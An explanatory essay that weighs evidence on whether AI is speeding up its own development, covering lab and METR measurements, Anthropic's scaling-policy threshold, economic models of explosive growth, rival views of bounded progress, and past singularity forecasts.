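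Claude Mythos Preview's 64% win rate is weaker evidence of good judgement than it first appears, because Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to go off course. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Claude's rising score on the first set suggests that it is improving, but not that it already chooses better than a good researcher.

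Anthropic also found that once Claude was writing most of the code, the people who reviewed it became a bottleneck, and employees came up with far more projects than the company could pursue. This fits Cotra's picture, in which a very large gain in labour produces a much smaller gain in overall progress.

In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though its AI wrote most of the company's production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, October 2026). An internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organization.

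Koray Kavukcuoglu, a Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI began to help more during the autumn, or if it helped with particular models without changing the long-term trend. An executive also has reasons to sound optimistic about his company's products. The October figures also come from the company, but they are better evidence because they describe a measured trend.

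If Google's measurements are right, writing most of the code with AI isn't enough to speed up progress noticeably. Anthropic may use AI more effectively than Google, or have more to gain from faster coding. Nobody outside the companies can tell which, because they use different indexes and METR has not published a comparable assessment of Google.

### What benchmarks miss

Both companies' indexes depend on benchmarks, and a model can do well on benchmarks without being equally good at a job. In March, METR looked at code changes that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark. METR's *Notes* report that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

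For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models whole tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, though two of Anthropic's Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

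The gap between those two models is a reason for caution about METR's figure of 1.9, which comes from the same type of index. If two models with almost equal scores can differ this much at real work, a rise in the score may also overstate or understate what a company has gained. The test covers only one organization's tasks, so it doesn't show which error is more common. It also measures models at a single moment, and they may have been improving quickly at the same tasks while still falling short of the standard.

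On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a serious problem in a closed loop, where AI systems would have to decide for themselves which changes were improvements.

Discoveries by people who use AI offer a check that doesn't depend on any benchmark. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August METR note by Cunningham and Nate Rush, examines public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Developers can't easily train a model to do well on such records, but discoveries come irregularly and lag behind the models that make them possible. Discoveries in algorithms bear most directly on recursive self-improvement, because better AI could speed up discoveries in mathematics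 or cybersecurity without making the next AI any quicker to build.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

For Anthropic, the question of whether progress has doubled also has a formal side. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

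- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double, according to Brinsa. A private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed two. From one of the leading indicators in the private version, METR calculated an acceleration of a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani,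 2026).

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In the spring, METR (2026) had similarly accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

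In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra replied on 6 November that, from her reading of the policy and METR's findings, it already had. On 9 November, in a document accompanying the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that these last two statements can both be true because the first concerned a single model, while the second was based on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Under the policy, expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold.

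Whether the pace of progress had already doubled remains in dispute. METR compared recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.6-fold. The policy also refers to overall capabilities, while METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks.

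Cotra's reading is reasonable, since METR's central estimate is about two and its team thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. But the uncertainty is large enough that Anthropic could be above or below the threshold on observed progress alone. Anthropic chose the threshold for its safety policy, and nothing in the mathematics of growth changes at a factor of two. A company could cross the threshold with a feedback loop still too weak to sustain its own acceleration.

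## Whether faster AI would mean explosive economic growth

Even if AI keeps speeding up its own development, the rest of the economy may not speed up with it. Many people who expect a singularity predict that it will bring explosive economic growth. This usually means that world output grows about ten times as fast as today, or roughly 30% a year. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* uses a range of 20% to 30%. At 3% a year, output doubles in 23 years and rises by about a third in a decade. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

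Some economists call this an "economic singularity". In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked whether progress in information technology could cross a boundary after which growth rises sharply. He set the threshold at growth of 20% a year. In his model, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, so growth is super-exponential but not singular in Ord's terms. In a model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), output becomes infinite at a finite date because capital and data each make the other grow faster.

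### When machines can do the work of people

An economy can build more machines much faster than it can raise more workers. At present the two need each other, so extra machines help less and less unless workers also become more productive. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, examine what happens if machines can do everything that people do. In the simplest case,

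output = A × machines + B × people

where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A is constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially, and people no longer limit output. If A rises, growth is faster than exponential. The robots might double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

Land and other natural resources would still be scarce. Trammell and Korinek deal with this by giving them a fixed 5% share of income. In the long run,

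growth of output = growth of technology / (1 − share of machines)

About a third of income now goes to the owners of machines, so technology that improves by 1% a year produces growth of about 1.5%. If machines did all the work, that share would be 95%, and the same 1% would produce growth of 20%. The calculation assumes that other inputs can partly replace land. If they can't, land's share of income rises and land eventually limits growth, though perhaps not soon, since people use less than a five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the ground as sunlight.

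None of this requires an intelligence explosion. Technology improves at a steady rate in both the land example and a simulation by Nordhaus. In the simulation, information capital, such as computers and software, gets 10% more productive every year and can replace labour fairly easily. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production would be enough to transform growth, but that automating research might not be.

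Economic growth has sped up before, which lends some support to the idea that it could do so again. In a 2008 essay, *Economics of the Singularity*, Robin Hanson estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The shift to farming made growth nearly 280 times as fast, and the shift to industry made it 60 times as fast again. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to roughly between three weeks and three months.

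Two changes are very few to extrapolate from, and their cause may no longer operate. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper, one participant suggests that population growth drove the past acceleration. This is the loop behind von Foerster's population formula, which has since failed. AI could restart that loop, since a company can turn extra income directly into extra AI workers. In their review *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) give this as one of three reasons to expect explosive growth. The others are that the AI workforce could expand very quickly and that automating many tasks in a short time would itself cause a jump in output. They considered nine counterarguments and found none decisive, but they thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because regulation or shortages of land, energy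 and capital might prevent it.

### The tasks that improve least

The main economic argument against explosive growth is that output depends on whatever improves least. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in 2017. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them ten times faster. Those nine hours shrink to 54 minutes, the tenth is unchanged, and the whole job takes 1.9 hours. It is about 5.3 times as fast as before. If AI did the nine hours' work instantly, the job would still take an hour, so it can never become more than ten times as fast. In general,

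speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share becomes.

Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes his evidence. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Jones also calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of the economy's inputs. That figure is illustrative and depends on his assumptions about what AI can replace.

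Spending patterns also give some support to the argument. Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 kinds of US goods and services between 1929 and 2012. Those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, so the economy shifted towards things that improved slowly. This shift slowed growth by only about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Information technology was a partial exception, because its share rose as it got cheaper.

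The weak-links argument is right that slow tasks limit the gains from speeding up the others, but the limit holds only while some tasks stay slow. If AI does 99% of a job instantly, the job can speed up at most a hundredfold, and at 100% there is no limit. Nordhaus makes the same point with aircraft, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth could accelerate once AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links, but he expects them to delay the large gains.

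People disagree most about how long the delay will be. Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti built a model in which automation accounts for about half of past growth, so ordinary growth of 2% a year already includes a great deal of it (Markus' Academy, *Past Automation and Future AI*, 2026). In results from their paper reported by Coey (*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, 2026), output is 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner.

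### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus proposed six tests of whether an economic singularity is approaching. In his model, the outcome depends on how easily information capital can replace other inputs, above all labour. If this elasticity of substitution is above 1, businesses use more and more information capital, its owners receive a growing share of income, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

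The readings in the table's middle column come from Nordhaus's 2017 manuscript, which uses data up to about 2015 and was published as an article in 2021. Those in the last column are from 1 July 2026 and come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and adds others.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's reading | Stanford's reading |
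| --- | --- | --- |
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: about 1 | Dropped: hard to track |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive, but about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Dropped: could point either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over 100 years away | One strong and two mild indicators |
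| Industries outside information technology show rapid gains that the figures for technology had missed | Negative | Dropped: hard to track |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two positive tests pointed to a distant date. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. Capital's share was about 40% in 2015 and rising by roughly half a percentage point a year, so it would reach 80% around 2100.

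That date comes from a straight-line projection, which can be badly wrong if growth stays ordinary for decades before it takes off, as it does in his own simulation. A participant in the forum discussion also objected that the tests use fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology changes. The tests are better at showing that an economic singularity had not begun by 2015 than at predicting when one might.

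Stanford's tracker has 12 indicators. In July, two showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both are weaker evidence than they seem, because they continued old upward trends. The lab compares recent data with what would be normal if each series had stayed around its 2010 level, so an old upward trend counts as evidence just by continuing. The most direct measures, growth in output and productivity, were both neutral.

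### What AI has added to output so far

The latest estimate of AI's effect on US output comes from *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, in which the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 the construction and equipment had raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which encourages people to spend, brings the effect to about 0.6%. These figures are total increases in the level of output, not increases in its annual growth rate.

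The effect is small because most of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imports, which add nothing to US output. The contribution looks much larger if imports are not subtracted. Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (Fortune, 2025). He cautioned at the time that, without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries to grow.

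Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because of its limitations. The true effect could therefore be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to resemble explosive growth. His simulation may also explain one of Stanford's mild signals, an indicator based on real interest rates that Stanford moved from neutral to mild by July. Real rates should rise if people expect to be much richer soon, because they have less reason to save. But in Furman's simulation, the boom raises interest rates simply by adding to demand.

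All of this comes from building AI and from the rise in share prices. Explosive growth would have to come from using AI to produce more, and Furman calls the signs of that "debatable and not large". *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026) reports that in July Furman guessed AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% to 2.5% a year, which would be a major improvement by normal standards, and rejected the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

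US productivity has grown faster in recent years, and economists disagree about why. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that businesses have started to benefit from their earlier investment in AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the pickup came before the spread of generative AI, although they think large and lasting effects are likely later.

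*America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns against crediting AI for recent US productivity growth. Huxiu's Chinese summary, *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), gives the main figures. Output per hour grew by 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Total factor productivity, which excludes gains from using more capital or labour, grew by only 0.07% after adjustment for how intensively businesses used their capital and labour. The analysis attributes the faster growth to companies that kept too many workers during the pandemic and later managed with fewer. None of six measures of AI use helped explain which industries had improved.

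Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These results are hard to reconcile with a large effect across the whole economy, though a few companies could still have made large gains. Slow adoption is part of the reason most companies reported no effect.

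### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues doubt that making AI better at AI research will always make it better at other work too. If they are right, weak growth figures may not be good evidence against an intelligence explosion. They separate narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are part of the feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. A model that writes and tests training code better can help its successor arrive sooner even if it is no better at running a hospital.

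Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three. Narrow capabilities rise by ten points with every doubling, so their progress accelerates. Broad capabilities rise by ten points with the first doubling, five with the second and two and a half with the third, perhaps because there is too little data about messy kinds of work. AI research would be speeding up, but the broad capabilities that matter to most businesses would still improve by ten points a year.

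Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is the more likely kind in the near term. It would be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics. They expect that AI could solve famous mathematical problems while progress elsewhere stayed slow. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, both fit that description. Carollo and colleagues cite the Navier–Stokes result as a sign that AI is speeding up research. An acceleration in narrow capabilities might barely affect growth figures for a time, because software is a small part of the economy and a proof has no market price.

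The separation between narrow and broad progress may not last, because a system used only to improve benchmark scores might find a way for models to learn new jobs from very few examples. Narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

AI could change a great deal even if growth stayed low. Jones points out that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers sooner, because breaking one link breaks the whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system, even if it had added almost nothing to economic growth.

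## Rapid but bounded progress as a rival expectation

Plenty of people think AI will transform medicine, science and most jobs without setting off an intelligence explosion. They expect progress to be rapid but bounded, and "bounded" can mean three things:

- A ceiling on capability. AI stops getting better at some level, because data, hardware or reasoning itself has no more to give.
- A limit on the speed of improvement. AI keeps getting better, but each advance takes a minimum of time or effort.
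- A limit on absorption. People, companies and governments can put AI to use only so fast, however capable it is.

A person can believe in any one of these limits and reject the others. Suppose AI matches the best human experts in every field next year and then never improves, and businesses put it to work within months. Progress would have a low ceiling but no other significant limit. Or suppose AI doubles in capability every year forever. After twenty years it would be about a million times as capable, but it would still be doubling only once a year. A superintelligence could also appear in a laboratory next spring while hospitals took until 2050 to reorganize around it.

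A limit on how quickly institutions such as hospitals can absorb AI does not contradict an intelligence explosion, which is a claim about AI capabilities. A ceiling on those capabilities contradicts it only if the ceiling is low, since an S-curve can rise a long way before levelling off. So someone who calls AI progress "bounded" may not disagree with people who expect an explosion.

### Amodei's compressed century

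In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. He rejected both the view that such AI would transform the world within seconds or days, which he called "the Singularity", and the view that it would add very little.

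Amodei listed several things that would hold AI back. Experiments on cells and animals take time because cells and animals can grow only so fast. Greater intelligence would not let physicists choose between current particle theories without data from a larger accelerator. No forecaster can predict chaotic systems far ahead. Legislation and habits change slowly, and AI cannot break the laws of physics. Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these obstacles eventually, for example by replacing some animal experiments with experiments on cells.

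For biology, he guessed that progress would be about ten times as fast as normal. Five to ten years would then bring the progress human scientists would otherwise make in 50 to 100, which he named the "compressed 21st century". Cancer death rates, for instance, have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At ten times that pace, they would fall by about 18% a year, and after ten years they would be at 13% of their current level.

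Amodei chose a figure as high as ten because he thinks that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could make them faster if they were smarter. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

Some waiting is unavoidable, which is why Amodei did not choose a hundredfold speed-up. Suppose a treatment needs five rounds of animal experiments, each taking three months and depending on the results of the last. That takes fifteen months however many AI scientists work on it, although they could run hundreds of such projects at once. This explains why Amodei's essay was open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, even though the average pace is at least as high in the first case.

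His view of AI itself has since changed a great deal. In 2024 he wrote in a footnote that AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeated his description of powerful AI and thought it might be only a year or two away. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview from June, reports that he said AI was raising research productivity by 20% to 30%, that this figure was growing, and that he expected no single moment when AI would run out of control. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

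His dates for medicine have hardly moved. The 2024 essay suggested that an aggressive timeline would bring the cures in 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036. The September essay gives 5 to 10 years for curing most major diseases, which is the same period. That makes sense if experiments and trials determine the timing.

Amodei no longer seems to expect natural limits to keep AI's progress manageable. At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future AI, and may lengthen the wait later.

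The 14-day wait sets a minimum generation time, and Ord showed that growth cannot become infinite unless generation times shrink towards zero. But a 14-day minimum still allows 26 generations a year. If each were 10% better than the last, AI would improve twelvefold in a year, and if each were twice as good, it would improve 67-million-fold. As long as training a leading model takes three months, the wait lengthens a generation by only about 15%, and other companies don't have to wait.

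Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept nearly everything Amodei says about biology, because AI research does not have to wait for animal experiments. Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Patel, a podcast host, thought until recently that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks automated research would then make so much progress in one year that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. On this view, superintelligence would arrive before the cures, and it might need fewer experiments to find them than the AI in Amodei's essay. The argument is strong against the 2024 footnote, which Amodei has largely abandoned, but weaker against his dates for medicine, since nobody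 knows how many experiments even a superintelligence could skip.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect the effects of AI to take decades. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes four processes that people often confuse. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each process has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in a laboratory need not bring sudden change elsewhere.

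In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In the world they describe, AI is far more advanced than today's, people and organizations remain in control of it, and controlling it makes up a growing share of people's work. They reject a fast takeoff and call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But they say that progress will not necessarily stop at the world they describe, and that they don't know what comes next. Their argument is mainly about how society absorbs AI. They also have some doubt about how fast AI will improve, but their argument doesn't depend on a limit to its capabilities.

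*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) added that "normal" does not mean predictable. Narayanan made the biggest qualification in a July 2026 talk to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He said that the framework is correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. This qualification makes the framework easier to defend but less useful in the present dispute, because a framework that holds only if no such break occurs cannot also be a reason to think one won't occur.

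Narayanan and Kapoor have started to look for that evidence separately. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) used *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* to announce a research organization that will, among other things, measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They see "a growing chasm" between tasks that a computer can check and open-ended ones. Their main evidence so far is the summer's test of agents on AI research that Salvaggio also relies on, so the two accounts should not count as independent.

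Kapoor and colleagues also criticize the compressed century as an example of technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's essay lists many obstacles. The two sides are fairly close on clinical trials. Amodei thinks trials of highly effective drugs could go much faster, and Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether computer simulation and better regulation could speed up testing. They disagree about whether such changes would take years or decades.

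Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because AI's effects arrive gradually, AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this doesn't follow, since the effects might be gradual only at first. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole disagreement depends on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can do, including managing other AIs. If it will, the history of electricity is a poor guide, because factory owners had to learn how to use electric motors, whereas an AI that could do any job could also reorganize the factory.

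This is a serious objection, but theahura's own account of how AI would reach that point is more gradual than the conclusion suggests. Companies would pay people to record themselves at work and add the recordings to the next training run. They would have to do this one kind of job at a time, with workers who agreed to it, and then wait for the new model. Under this method, slow absorption could even slow AI's improvement, because a model can't learn a job from recordings until somebody has collected them.

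### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued in July 2026 that AI self-improvement shows diminishing returns. He places the limit within AI research itself, so his claim contradicts an intelligence explosion more directly than a claim about limits in hospitals or factories would. He also compared METR's time horizons with much shorter ones on internal work at OpenAI and Google. The gap suggests that test scores overstate what AI adds to research, which fits his view.

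Interconnects expects large numbers of agents to produce repetition, which is one reason returns might diminish. Salvaggio suggests this happens because the agents are usually copies of models with the same training. A thousand copies of one model tend to converge on the same ideas, unlike a thousand researchers with different educations. Developers could train more varied models, but this is harder than running more copies of the best one.

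Progress can be rapid even with diminishing returns. Suppose automation makes AI research ten times as fast at first, but each further year's worth of progress takes 20% longer than the one before. The first calendar year brings six years' worth of progress at the old pace, the second nearly three and the third just under two. After four and a half years, research is back to its old speed. People living through the first year could easily mistake this for the start of an explosion, because it is difficult to notice that each step is taking longer than the last when the steps take only weeks.

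*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the same doubts as Naam but also offers a good answer to them. Returns diminish within a paradigm (one general way of building AI), but a sufficiently capable AI might discover a new one where easy improvements remain. The essay predicts something like this in the coming decade, at first through human researchers working with agents on problems that neither could solve alone. If this happened every time returns began to fall, progress might never slow for long. However, finding a new paradigm is the kind of open-ended research that agents did badly in the summer's test.

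The measurements from the companies don't settle the matter. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, which is hard to reconcile with returns that have already collapsed. Google DeepMind's steady rate, however, is what Naam would predict. Both results are compatible with returns that diminish slowly while companies put more and more compute and AI labour into research.

### The proofs of late 2026

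The AI proofs of autumn 2026 look like an obvious test of the two expectations. In September, Aaronson (2026) recalled in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that twenty years earlier, computer scientists like him would have said to wake them when AI solved the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems each with a million-dollar prize. He wrote that AI had now done so, and that he was tired of people who answered each new feat by naming a harder one.

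The Riemann hypothesis came next. In the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs, five hours apart, of VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture about which calculations are too long to be practical. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, took that week as a sign that the singularity might have begun.

The proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI could never do original mathematics, or that it would level off well below the best mathematicians. They are only weak evidence against the positions described here, because Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included proving unsolved theorems, and Kapoor and colleagues had written ten days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI was improving rapidly wherever a computer could check the result.

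Automatic checking makes an unreliable model far more useful. Suppose a model finds a correct proof only once in a thousand attempts. If it makes 5,000 attempts, it has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, and a proof checker such as Lean can pick out the correct proofs. Without a checker, somebody would have to read all 5,000 attempts to find the five or so that are correct. Developers can also train the model on the checker's results.

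Most of the other limits don't apply to mathematics either, since it needs no animals, factories or clinical trials. Certifying the proof of the Riemann hypothesis took a day, while a new drug takes years to win approval. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000. Mathematicians still need time to learn from the proof, so even here there is some limit on how fast people can absorb results.

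Both expectations are therefore consistent with the proofs, and the disagreement is about how much AI research resembles mathematics. Patel thinks the progress in checkable subjects will extend to AI research next. A computer can quickly check some parts of that research, such as whether a program runs faster, but not whether a change will help the largest models or whether a line of research was worth starting.

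Results outside mathematics would be more revealing. Bauschard mentions a Stanford physicist who spent months developing a proposal about quantum gravity with an OpenAI model, and a historian who used one to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808. No program can check either result. If physicists and historians begin to accept such work regularly, that would count against the idea that AI's gains stop where automatic checking stops. Experts will need time to judge the work, so this evidence will arrive much later than the proofs did.

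### Observations that would favour one expectation

Few people in this dispute are certain. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. An observation is useful here if the two would predict it differently. Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Those abilities would be little evidence for or against an explosion, because Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, would presumably expect them too.

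Deliberate restraint could also make the evidence harder to interpret. If generation times stop falling because Anthropic and others have agreed to wait, that would not show a natural limit. The table applies only if nobody is deliberately holding progress back. Its last row concerns only absorption, so a negative result would be compatible with an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories.

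| What to watch | Favours an explosion | Favours bounded progress | Limit it tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time from one AI generation to the next | Falls from months to weeks and keeps falling | Settles at a minimum | Speed |
| Progress while research compute and staff stay level | Keeps accelerating | Slows down | Speed |
| Extra spending on research agents | Keeps buying improvements at a similar or falling cost | Buys repetition until people supply new ideas | Speed |
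| Pace at other developers | Google DeepMind and others accelerate too | Most keep a steady pace despite using AI heavily | Speed |
| Work that is hard to check | Agents choose research directions as well as leading scientists do | The gap between checkable and open-ended work stays wide | Speed or ceiling |
| Gains from each new generation | Stay large after AI passes the best experts | Shrink in many kinds of work at once, even with more compute | Ceiling |
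| Time from a promising drug to its approval | Falls to months | Stays at several years | Absorption |

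## When people expect it, and how earlier dates have fared

Most of the evidence that would settle this dispute does not exist yet, so people argue about forecasts. They have been predicting dates for the singularity, or for the machines that would cause it, for more than sixty years, and some of those dates have passed.

Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no machine meets his strict definition even today.

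Vinge made two forecasts in his 1993 paper. At the top he wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but by 2023 they did not. Later in the paper he was more careful. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and 2030 is still four years away. In 2003 Vinge still found this range reasonable, though in a 2005 talk he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing".

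Neither of Kurzweil's two main dates has arrived yet. He has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which he treats as the arrival of human-level AI. In this test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing expected machines to fool about 30% of judges by 2000, after five minutes of questioning. That was too early, but in 2025 judges in a five-minute version took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The test in Kurzweil's 2002 bet on his date, against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, is harder because each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

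He puts the singularity itself around 2045, according to the archived encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*. In his 2005 book, he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time of writing. He based that figure on the falling price of computing, so it could prove right for hardware even if nobody knew how to compare machine intelligence with human intelligence.

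### A study of 95 predictions

Judging how well people make this kind of forecast takes more than a few famous cases. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI from a collection going back to 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, usually by taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range, so Vinge's "2005 to 2030" would become 2017.

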